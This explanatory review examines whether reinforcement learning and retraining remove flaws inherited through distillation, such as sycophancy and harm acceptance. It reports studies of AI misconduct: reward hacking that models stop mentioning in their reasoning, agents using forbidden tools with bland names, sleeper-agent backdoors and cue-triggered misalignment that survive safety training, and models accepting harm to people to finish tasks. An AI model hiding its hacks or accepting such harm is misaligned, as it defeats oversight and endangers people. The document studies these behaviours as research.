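Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as DeepSeek did for R1. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a prompt $x$, training then looks for the answer probabilities $p(y \mid x)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; b \sum_y p(y \mid x) \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

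Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, $p_0$ is the starting model's probability for it, and $b$ is the weight of the penalty.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard solution. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivation adds a term $\lambda$ for that constraint, then sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

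$$r(x,y) - b\left(\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Only the reward and the two probabilities differ between answers, so rearranging gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{b}\right)$$

Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that depends on its reward. Dividing one answer's probability by another's gives the odds between them:

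$$\frac{p(y_1 \mid x)}{p(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{p_0(y_1 \mid x)}{p_0(y_2 \mid x)} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{b}\right)$$

If two answers earn the same reward, the exponential that multiplies their odds is 1, so the odds don't change. For example, a student that inherited odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a flattering answer over an honest one would keep those odds if both answers earned the same reward.

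| Reward for the flattering answer, compared with the honest one | New odds of flattery | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Lower by 2b | 0.54 to 1 | 35% |
| Lower by 6b | 0.01 to 1 | 1% |
| Higher by 1b | 10.9 to 1 | 92% |

If $b$ is 0.1, a gap of 2b is 0.2 points of reward. Halving $b$ has the same effect as doubling the gap.

The inherited odds still matter after training. A student of a less flattering teacher might start with odds of flattery of 1 to 4, or 20%. A gap of 2b against flattery would lower that to about 3%, compared with 35% for the first student. The first student's odds remain 16 times as high whatever the gap, but with a gap of 6b both students would flatter so rarely that the difference hardly matters.

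A grader that penalizes only some forms of a flaw can make the other forms more common. Suppose 60% of a student's answers contain blatant flattery, 20% contain subtle flattery and 20% are honest. If the reward is 6b lower for blatant flattery but the same for subtle flattery and honesty, blatant flattery almost disappears, and subtle flattery and honest answers each rise to about 50%. Total flattery falls from 80% to about 50%, but subtle flattery more than doubles.

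Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same solution to work out when training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic. If a fraction $q$ of the starting model's answers agree with a user's false belief, training changes that fraction by

$$\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/b)$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the average over the others, and $Z$ is the average over all of them. Agreement rises when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because these are averages of exponentials, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can raise the rate even when agreeing answers score lower on average.

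They then tested whether publicly available reward models favored agreeing with users or correcting them. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the rest. A single reward model can therefore reduce inherited sycophancy on most prompts and increase it on others.

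Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest deduction for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising. Where this deduction is needed, it returns the rate of agreement exactly to the starting model's. It therefore prevents new flattery but leaves all the inherited flattery in place, and a developer would need a larger deduction to reduce that.

### Where real training departs from the formula

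The formula describes the end of a fully successful training run, but real runs stop earlier and learn from a limited sample of answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if the model never samples a correct answer to a problem, training has no success to reinforce. Similarly, if a flaw appears in every sampled answer, training has no answer without the flaw to reinforce.

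The reference model may also change during training. DeepSeek kept updating R1's, so the penalty no longer tied R1 to its original behaviour. If each round reached its optimum, six rounds with a reward gap of 1b would have the same effect as one round with a gap of 6b, but a gap of zero would change nothing however many rounds were run.

Without a penalty, reinforcement learning can change the relative odds of two actions even when they earn the same reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, analyses a simple model that chooses between a few actions. Each training step changes an action's score in proportion to how often the model chooses it, multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. If two actions earn the same above-average reward, the one the model chooses more often therefore gets the larger increase.

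Suppose 40% of a student's answers are correct and flattering, 10% are correct and plain, and 50% are wrong. The reward is 1 for any correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Among correct answers, the odds of flattery start at 4 to 1. Under Geodesic's equations, they reach about 30 to 1 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, even though flattering and plain correct answers earn the same reward. These figures assume that training uses exact averages. With small samples, chance early in training can make plain answers dominate instead.

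Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that language models behave this way. To help settle the matter, it proposes training a model to show a habit that doesn't affect its reward, such as calling software bugs goblins, and seeing whether the habit survives reinforcement learning.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a very small penalty can also drive a real model towards a few correct answers, because repeating one correct answer is easier to learn than reproducing the full range. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not remove. Any quirks in the surviving answers that the reward does not score would then appear in nearly all the model's answers.

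The formula also applies only to prompts that training covers. On other prompts, the model's behaviour depends on how the training generalises. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small model with two characters. "Alice" correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B. "Bob" did the reverse. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

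The team then rewarded correct answers on questions labelled A. The model adopted the Alice character almost every time, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. Its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero because the reward, though never applied to B questions, had selected a character that refused them.

In another version, the characters' behaviour depended on the task's year. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed that year but left 2027 unchanged. A flaw can therefore survive several rounds of fresh training if each round covers only situations that have already come up. Barzdukas and colleagues designed the characters to produce this result, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

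### Choosing between three teachers' styles

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, tested how reinforcement learning affects habits whose source is known. They pretrained small models of 150 million or 1 billion weights from scratch on mathematical text and several sets of worked solutions. GPT-3.5 had written one set as computer code, Mixtral-8x7B another as code in a different format, and Llama 3.1 405B a third in ordinary prose. The formats differed enough to show which teacher's style a model was using. The team then trained the models on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

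The models quickly settled on one style and suppressed the others. In the main example, a 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to GPT-3.5's style within one pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose most during the switch. The style a model settled on was usually the most accurate one, but not always the most common at the start. One model began with 62% of its answers in Mixtral's style and 28% in GPT-3.5's, and ended up using GPT-3.5's.

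This goes further than the formula predicts. With a right-or-wrong reward, all correct answers keep their inherited odds relative to one another. Even if GPT-3.5's style had been right twice as often as Mixtral's, the formula would still predict roughly equal shares for the two styles. The difference probably arose because the model learned to prefer one style across all problems, much as Barzdukas and colleagues' model chose between Alice and Bob.

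Reinforcement learning can also favor a teacher's less accurate style if the student has seen enough of it. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of Mixtral's material in pretraining, the model began with a similar mix of styles but settled on Mixtral's, although GPT-3.5's was more accurate at the start. The model's final accuracy was lower as a result.

A stronger penalty preserved some of the prose answers and gave similar accuracy. The team also followed a model trained only on GPT-3.5's solutions. At first, the model used both single and double quotation marks around its code descriptions. During reinforcement learning it settled on one kind, although the reward checked only the final answer. This is a small, harmless example of an unscored habit becoming more fixed, as Geodesic's toy model would predict.

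The larger models usually ended up answering in prose, even in a case where prose was the least common format at the start. So the same teachers' material can leave different habits in small and large students.

### Staying close to the starting model

Reinforcement learning seems to disturb a model's other abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on unrelated skills. With reinforcement learning, those skills stayed nearly unchanged as the model improved at its new task, even though the training had no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar improvements but caused substantial forgetting.

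They attribute this to the source of the training answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, while fine-tuning can pull the model towards answers it would almost never give. To test this, they compared four training methods. The model forgot less with the two methods that used its own answers, whether or not it also learned from wrong answers.

Forgetting depended more on how far training moved the model from its original behaviour than on which training method was used. The KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-recognition experiment, and 71% in the language models. Fine-tuning the toy model on the correct answers closest to its original behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

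Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying conditions, that training with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting one. That model would keep the inherited odds between correct answers, whereas in Geodesic's toy model the more common correct answer becomes even more likely relative to the others. The results differ because they idealise the training updates differently. The proof treats each step as filtering out wrong answers and fitting the model to the rest, which preserves the odds, while Geodesic's steps change the odds by adjusting each answer's score directly. Both results imply that a reward for correctness alone won't remove a common habit that appears in correct answers.

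Shenfeld and colleagues also checked a result that bears on how durable such training is. Earlier research cited by Thinking Machines Lab had found that reinforcement learning changed only small parts of a network. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this happened because the training software stored numbers too coarsely to register small changes. When the software stored numbers more precisely, performance was the same and the changes were no longer confined to small parts of the network.

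The experiments measured useful skills, and the largest language model tested had only a few billion weights. But if training keeps a model close to its starting point, it should preserve unrelated faults as well as unrelated skills. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) makes a theoretical version of this argument for safety. If safe behaviour is statistically independent of success at the task, training for success leaves it unchanged, whether the starting model was safe or unsafe.

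*Value Drifts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the values that models express. Supervised fine-tuning set these values early, and they persisted through later stages. Preference optimisation on widely used datasets barely changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers built pairs with clearly different values, the same kind of training could override what fine-tuning had taught. This fits the formula, in which a small reward gap leaves the inherited odds almost unchanged and a large one overwhelms them.

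### Reversion towards pretraining

A correction may also wear off under later training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity. The paper treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, and proves under certain assumptions that a small amount of new training harms the model's fit to a small dataset far more than its fit to a large one, roughly in inverse proportion to their sizes. If the data used to correct a model is a thousandth the size of its pretraining corpus, new training does on the order of a thousand times as much damage to the correction as to the fit to the pretraining data.

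In one experiment, models were fine-tuned on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, such as safe replies, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples behaved better at first but lost their good behaviour faster. The decline slowed after the initial drop, which was steeper in larger models and in versions of a model with more pretraining.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and the later examples deliberately taught bad behaviour, so they don't show that a model reverts without such training. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) describes a milder case, in which fine-tuning on harmless data partly undoes behaviour a model learned earlier. Its explanation is that large changes early in training set a direction along which later training tends to move the model back.

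If elasticity holds generally, a flaw's origin affects how long a correction lasts. A flaw from pretraining could return after a later update because the model learned it from a huge amount of data. Unrelated training might weaken a flaw that a student learned from only a few thousand of its teacher's answers, but by the same reasoning it might also weaken a correction learned from a few thousand examples.

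### How much post-training makes a model forget

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measured what models lose during ordinary post-training. They compared nearly 30 pairs, each consisting of a model before and after a training stage, on about 100 subjects from 12 public tests. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, because average scores can hide losses: a model may forget one fact while learning another.

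Some of these changes are luck, since a model can guess a multiple-choice answer. With $k$ options and accuracy $a$ before and after training, the share of questions that should change from right to wrong by chance is

$$\frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1} \times (1 - a_{\text{after}})$$

Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 14% of answers changing from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 2 of those 14 points, so the model forgot roughly 12% of the answers, which is more than the 10-point fall in accuracy.

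Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with moderate defined as 10% to 20%. When base models went through reasoning training, they generally forgot little, but the loss was moderate for general knowledge and high for questions about culture. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic, where the training was concentrated and corrected many errors. Much of what the models knew about other subjects survived.

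Larger models tended to forget less. Training on a narrow range of material caused more forgetting, and a group of models trained on code forgot a great deal. Some of this apparent forgetting was a change in answer format, since these models sometimes gave a number when the test asked for a letter. Intellect-2, which developers made by training a finished model further with reinforcement learning, hardly changed, but it also improved little on the mathematics it was trained on.

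Harmon and colleagues grouped reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on reasoning examples because the two produced similar patterns of forgetting. This seems at odds with Shenfeld and colleagues' results, but the models' developers had used different data and amounts of training, so the comparison wasn't controlled. The study also measured the loss of knowledge, and habits such as flattery may be easier or harder to lose than facts. Experiments that retrain the student models of flawed teachers are a more direct test.

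### Does much longer training change the picture?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything it couldn't already do. The usual test compares the trained model with many attempts by the original. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got wrong when it gave its most likely answer, but got right after training. The original model solved about 24% of them with one random attempt at each, and all 29 with 64 attempts at each. Training mainly increased the likelihood of solutions the model could already produce, although longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

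Studies of longer training runs have found larger changes. ProRL extended training to thousands of steps and found that performance kept improving, according to *Aryabhata 2* (2026), while a related method, BroRL, sampled more answers per prompt to make finding rare successes more likely. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes ProRL's stronger claim that, after long training, a model can solve some problems the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

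*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a controlled experiment in which researchers pretrained a model on simple symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew exactly what it had seen, and then rewarded only correct final answers. The trained model combined the steps into strategies that solved problems the original model rarely solved, even when the original was given far more attempts. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of the original model's ability.

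These studies concern problem-solving, so applying them to inherited flaws is partly guesswork. Longer training should reduce a flaw further if the reward penalizes it. If the reward doesn't score the flaw, longer training adds no pressure against it, and under Geodesic's toy model, a common flaw has more time to become dominant.

Geodesic's toy model also includes a case where honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating always earns the reward. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns honest work first. With enough further training it switches to cheating, because only cheating can earn the reward on more than 80% of tasks. A clean teacher would delay this switch but not prevent it. Geodesic argued when announcing its research plans that misalignment from long reinforcement learning of this kind may be difficult to remove afterwards.

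### Which flaws are exposed to correction?

The cases and experiments so far suggest how different flaws should fare in a new round of reinforcement learning.

| Flaw | Does it appear in training answers? | How does the reward treat it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in ordinary chats, with a sycophancy score | Often | Lowers the score | Falls sharply |
| Guessing at obscure facts, with right-or-wrong scoring | Often | Sometimes pays | Persists or grows |
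| Goblin metaphors, with a reward for correct answers | Sometimes | Ignores it | Persists, or drifts up or down |
| Denying facts about China, in training on mathematics | Almost never | Never scores it | Largely persists |
| Refusing requests that contain a hidden trigger | Almost never | Rarely scores it | Largely persists |

OpenAI scored GPT-5 directly for sycophancy, so it fits the first row of the table. The table may also help explain why Gemini scored similarly on many safety tests before and after reinforcement learning, if its rewards rarely distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones. Google DeepMind did not test that explanation in its comparison.

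Rare flaws change slowly even when the reward penalizes them. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change depends on $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of answers with the flaw. This is 0.25 for a flaw that appears in half of all answers and about 0.001 for one that appears in one answer in 1,000. Under light training, the same reward gap therefore moves the common flaw about 250 times as many percentage points as the rare one. This matters much more when the rare flaw is an agent deleting someone's files than when it is a clumsy metaphor.

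A flaw that appears in almost every answer is just as hard to remove at first. If a model says in 999 answers out of 1,000 that the year is 2024, $q(1-q)$ is again about 0.001, because the model almost never produces a correct answer to reward. Supervised fine-tuning can help by supplying correct examples, after which the model may give the right year often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen that answer.

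A developer can make reinforcement learning act on a flaw it would otherwise miss by adding prompts that bring the flaw out and a grader that recognises it. For the agent that deletes files, this could mean thousands of practice tasks in which deleting files looks useful but is unnecessary, each scored on whether the files survive and whether the agent finishes the job.

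## When a flawed student is retrained, does the flaw go away?

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested whether retraining removes an inherited flaw in students with 7 to 8 billion weights. They planted a flaw in a teacher, trained students on its answers, and then retrained those students alongside students of an unaltered teacher.

### Planting the flaw

The flaw was a willingness to let people be harmed if that helped finish a job. ManagerBench tests for this by putting a model in charge of an operation and making it choose between the operation's goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance is the share of these scenarios in which the model chooses the safer option. In a second set of scenarios, only property is at risk, and a model that also chooses the safer option there is overly cautious.

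To make the teachers, Tang and Yen had another AI model, Claude Fable 5, write 22 short scenarios that each stopped at a decision. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to continue with the harmful choice and another to continue with the safe one, while disturbing each copy's internal activity to push it the other way. A choice that survives the disturbance should be more firmly learned. Harm avoidance was 51% in the original model, 25% in the harm-accepting copy and 56% in the harm-avoiding copy. Neither copy changed significantly on knowledge tests or in how often it complied with openly harmful requests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the difference in harm avoidance.

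All three versions of the teacher then answered the same science and technical questions. The team kept about 6,900 questions that all three had answered correctly, and trained each student on one version's answers. These questions and answers contained no harmful requests or refusals. Two of the students, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B, come from different model families than the teacher. The third, Qwen2.5-7B, is an older model from the teacher's developer, with a different base.

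Harm avoidance followed the teacher in all three students. The table gives the two with the largest differences.

| Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.9% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Granite avoided harm slightly more often after learning from the harm-accepting teacher than before, but its score was 16.6 points lower than when it learned from the original teacher. A developer who compared the model only with its earlier version would conclude that the harm-accepting teacher had improved it slightly, and would miss the effect of the teacher's flaw.

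If accepting harm counts as the flaw, the retention ratio is 0.70 for Qwen and 0.84 for Granite, which is high for material that had nothing to do with the flaw. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral teacher. Ministral still followed its teacher, though by smaller margins, while Granite's three students were almost identical.

The trait also passed to students that were never trained on the teacher's text. In an on-policy version, the students wrote all the answers and a Qwen teacher only scored them. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4% of scenarios when the harm-accepting teacher scored its answers, compared with 35.5% when the original did. For Granite, the figures were 33.4% and 39.5%. A developer who uses an old model to score a new one's answers could teach it the old flaw during the training meant to remove it.

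### A signal in 2% of the text

To find what carried the trait, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, the places in an answer where the two altered teachers would have continued differently. They gave both teachers the same beginning of an answer and recorded the token each ranked most likely to come next. They marked the position if the teacher that had written the answer predicted the actual token and the other did not.

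Divergence tokens occurred at about 2% of positions. The words there look harmless, so a person checking the answers for signs of danger would find nothing to remove. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its uses by the harm-accepting teacher and in none of its uses by the harm-avoiding one. "Hold" was a divergence token in 39% of its uses by the harm-avoiding teacher and in none by the harm-accepting one.

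The team then trained new students that learned nothing from the marked positions. The gap in harm avoidance between the students of the two altered teachers fell from 23.5 points to 9.5 in Granite and from 27.7 to 19.6 in Qwen. Skipping the same number of random positions did not narrow the gap, so these few marked tokens passed on far more of the trait than an equal number of random ones.

Retraining did little to fix the flaw in Qwen. The gap between the two students narrowed, but nearly all of that came from the harm-avoiding teacher's student, which fell from 58.7% to 51.3%. The harm-accepting teacher's student rose only from 31.0% to 31.7%. In Granite, the harm-accepting teacher's student improved more, from 28.1% to 36.8%, but remained well short of the original teacher's student at 44.7%.

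Rewording the answers did not remove the trait either. Tang and Yen had each of the untrained students paraphrase all the teachers' answers, then trained new students on the results. In every combination, the harm-avoiding teacher's student still avoided harm more often than the harm-accepting teacher's student. After Qwen2.5-7B paraphrased the answers, more than 90% of the marked words remained, and the teachers still diverged at roughly two-thirds of the marked words.

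Replacing answers worked better, as it had in Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini. Replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's raised Qwen's harm avoidance from 31.0% to 47.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate for a student trained only on the original teacher's answers. Granite needed three-quarters of the answers replaced.

### The gap before and after retraining

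A developer who discovers the flaw only in the finished student has to retrain it. Tang and Yen tried three ways, each with 5,000 examples. General preference optimisation taught the student to prefer the safer of two answers, using pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Targeted preference optimisation used pairs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in the style of ManagerBench. In one, a night-shift manager on an urban rail line can cut the power before a repair and miss the morning opening, or let a technician work on the live track. Half of the targeted pairs concerned harm to people. The other half concerned only damage to property, and the preferred answer was to accept the damage and finish the job. The third method was supervised fine-tuning on safety answers.

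| Student | Retraining | Harm avoidance, original teacher | Harm avoidance, harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6% | 31.0% | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General preference optimisation | 52.1% | 39.3% | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted preference optimisation | 54.0% | 38.9% | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 3.1% | 3.5% | −0.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7% | 28.1% | 16.6 |
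| Granite-4.1-8B | General preference optimisation | 72.5% | 65.5% | 7.0 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Targeted preference optimisation | 62.6% | 55.0% | 7.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 7.6% | 4.1% | 3.5 |

Preference optimisation raised harm avoidance in every student, but the gap due to the teacher shrank much less in Qwen than in Granite. General preference optimisation cut the gap by about 12% in Qwen and 58% in Granite (calculated from unrounded rates). Targeted preference optimisation, which trained students on almost exactly the decisions in the test, left Qwen's gap as wide as before.

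Retraining made the flaw less common, but for Qwen it helped less than having a better teacher. After general preference optimisation, the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student avoided harm 39.3% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the original teacher's Qwen student with no safety training. For Granite, retraining helped more than having a better teacher, raising the harm-accepting teacher's student from 28.1% to 65.5%.

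Granite's gap might have narrowed only because both students were moving towards the top of the scale, so odds give a fairer comparison. In theory, preference optimisation has the same optimal solution as reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which here was the distilled student. If this training favours the safe choice equally in both students, the ratio of their odds of avoiding harm should stay the same.

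Before retraining, the odds of avoiding harm were 2.07 times as high for the original teacher's Granite student as for the other Granite student. After retraining, the first avoided harm 72.5% of the time and the second 65.5%, which lowered the ratio to 1.39. If the ratio had stayed at 2.07, the second would have avoided harm only 56% of the time, so retraining did weaken the flaw Granite had inherited. In Qwen, the ratio fell only slightly, from 1.86 to 1.68. This calculation is rough because the theory applies to each scenario separately, while these rates are averages over many scenarios.

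Qwen's retention ratio fell further, from 0.70 to 0.47, but mostly because the comparison student improved.

Supervised fine-tuning left the smallest gap, but it was the worst of the three methods because it nearly closed the gap by making every student much worse. The students avoided harm in fewer than 8% of scenarios and complied with at least 60% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Their accuracy on technical questions they hadn't trained on fell from 55–64% to 37–43%.

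HarmBench refusals alone could make the harm-accepting teacher's student look slightly safer than the original teacher's student. After general preference optimisation, the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student complied with 4% of the test's requests, compared with 7% for the original teacher's student, but it was still more willing to put people at risk to finish a job.

Some of Granite's improvement also reflected greater caution in general. When only property was at stake, the original teacher's student went ahead with the job 86% of the time before general preference optimisation and 69% afterwards. The other student's rate fell from 93% to 75%.

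### How far the result reaches

Tang and Yen retrained each student only once. When they repeated the original distillation with different random seeds, harm avoidance sometimes shifted by 4 to 9 points, so the 1.8-point narrowing in Qwen is too small to mean much. The 7.0-point gap left in Granite is no larger than some of those shifts, so another Granite student might not have kept a gap that large. Qwen's remaining 12.8-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. In both students, the seed used for the retraining test had also produced the largest original gap of the three seeds, measured between the two altered teachers.

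The experiment did not include large-scale reinforcement learning. The students learned from fixed pairs of answers rather than from scores on their own decisions. The retraining also updated only a set of added weights, for two passes through the data. A developer could give a student far more practice, and a large enough difference in reward should outweigh the inherited tendency. The students already made the safe choice fairly often before this retraining, so a reward would have had plenty of good behaviour to strengthen.

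Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Applying this method to two students that differ only in their teacher could show whether the reward is acting on the inherited difference or just improving both students together.

Good traits can survive later training too. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained AI agents for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured persistence as

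$$\frac{\text{safety after both} - \text{safety after helpfulness training alone}}{\text{safety after safety training alone} - \text{safety after helpfulness training alone}}$$

This resembles the retention ratio, with an earlier stage of training in place of the teacher. A value of 0 means that helpfulness training erased the earlier gains, and 1 means that it preserved all of them. The gains largely persisted in every model tested, so part of the persistence that makes flaws hard to remove also protects earlier corrections.

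A trait learned from a teacher may be harder to remove than one added in post-training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) trained students by on-policy distillation from a teacher whose safety came from its pretraining. Later fine-tuning weakened these students' safety less than that of students given ordinary safety post-training. The advantage disappeared under heavily harmful fine-tuning, and the study had only one such teacher. If harmful traits behave the same way, later fine-tuning could undo a correction added in post-training but leave the inherited flaw.

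### Removing a flaw or hiding it

A flaw can also stop showing up on a test while remaining in the model. Tang and Yen found signs of this in PropensityBench, which tests whether an agent uses a forbidden tool when the permitted one keeps failing. Both versions of the test describe the tool's harmful consequences, but one gives the tool an alarming name, such as "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access", and the other gives it a bland name, such as "enable_direct_log_access_mode".

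General preference optimisation cut misuse by the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student from 75% to 26% when the tools had alarming names, with any tool use counted as misuse. When the tools had bland names, misuse fell only from 86% to 70%. The student seems to have learned in large part to avoid tools that sound dangerous. Even the 26% is probably too low, because the retrained student left more than half of the scenarios unfinished, which were scored as safe. If all of those counted as failures, the rate would be about 81%.

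MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar in a model that became more widely misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Ordinary safety training, which used reinforcement learning on chat-style prompts, made the model behave well in tests that resembled chats, but misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. A broader range of safety training prompts worked better, as one would expect if the original prompts covered too few situations. Some misalignment also survived when the team trained a model on episodes filtered to remove the cheating.

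In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that retraining can remove a flaw only partly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code without warning the user. Earlier research had found that this training makes models misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. After this, the models could pass the standard test questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But even after 10,000 examples, they still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the insecure-code training, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

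Mixing good examples in with the bad ones had much the same effect. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the mixture. When a system prompt asked for the answer in a code template, the rate was 25%, and it was 22% even with a fifth of the mixture insecure. In another version, the bad examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the good ones were safe recipes without fish. A GPT-4o model trained on one poisonous recipe in five gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

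Developers often mix an older model's answers with a much larger amount of clean material, so an inherited flaw could become conditional in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues planted far worse examples than most teachers would supply, and they note that the remedies also reduced misbehaviour when the cue was present. But a tester who uses only standard questions would not learn how much misbehaviour remains. The best-known precedent is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors planted in that study survived standard safety training, and that training against them sometimes made models better at recognising the trigger.

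In October 2026, Google reported a different kind of concealment in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning and was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The model's use of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%, but the share of its hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%.

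If those signs fairly reflect the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46. A developer who counted only the words would have concluded that the flaw had more than halved, when it had grown. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the decline in this one.

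Such a model would also be a riskier teacher. If the developer had trained a successor on its answers after removing every attempt whose reasoning mentioned a hack, the filter would have missed 11% of the hacks at the start of this run and 36% at the end.

### Starting again with a fresh network

The strongest evidence that a new round of training can permanently remove something from a model comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous abilities. Most unlearning methods only suppress the ability, and a few steps of fine-tuning bring it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that training a fresh network on the corrected model's outputs can make the removal last.

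Lee and colleagues began with a small model that had learned English and Korean, and tried to remove the Korean. They trained a second model on English alone to serve as an ideal teacher. They then trained two students, the bilingual model and a network with random weights, to match this teacher's output probabilities on both languages. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly. But when they were later trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly, while the fresh one learned it about as slowly as the English-only teacher did. Two models that give nearly identical answers can therefore differ in what a little training will bring back.

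A developer would rarely have such an ideal teacher, so the team used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, then trained a fresh network on its outputs. The fresh network again resisted relearning much better than its teacher. They got similar results when they removed multiplication and division from a model but kept addition and subtraction. One unlearning method, which had damaged the teacher's addition and subtraction, worked less well.

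Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a cheaper version that starts from a damaged copy of the teacher:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N$$

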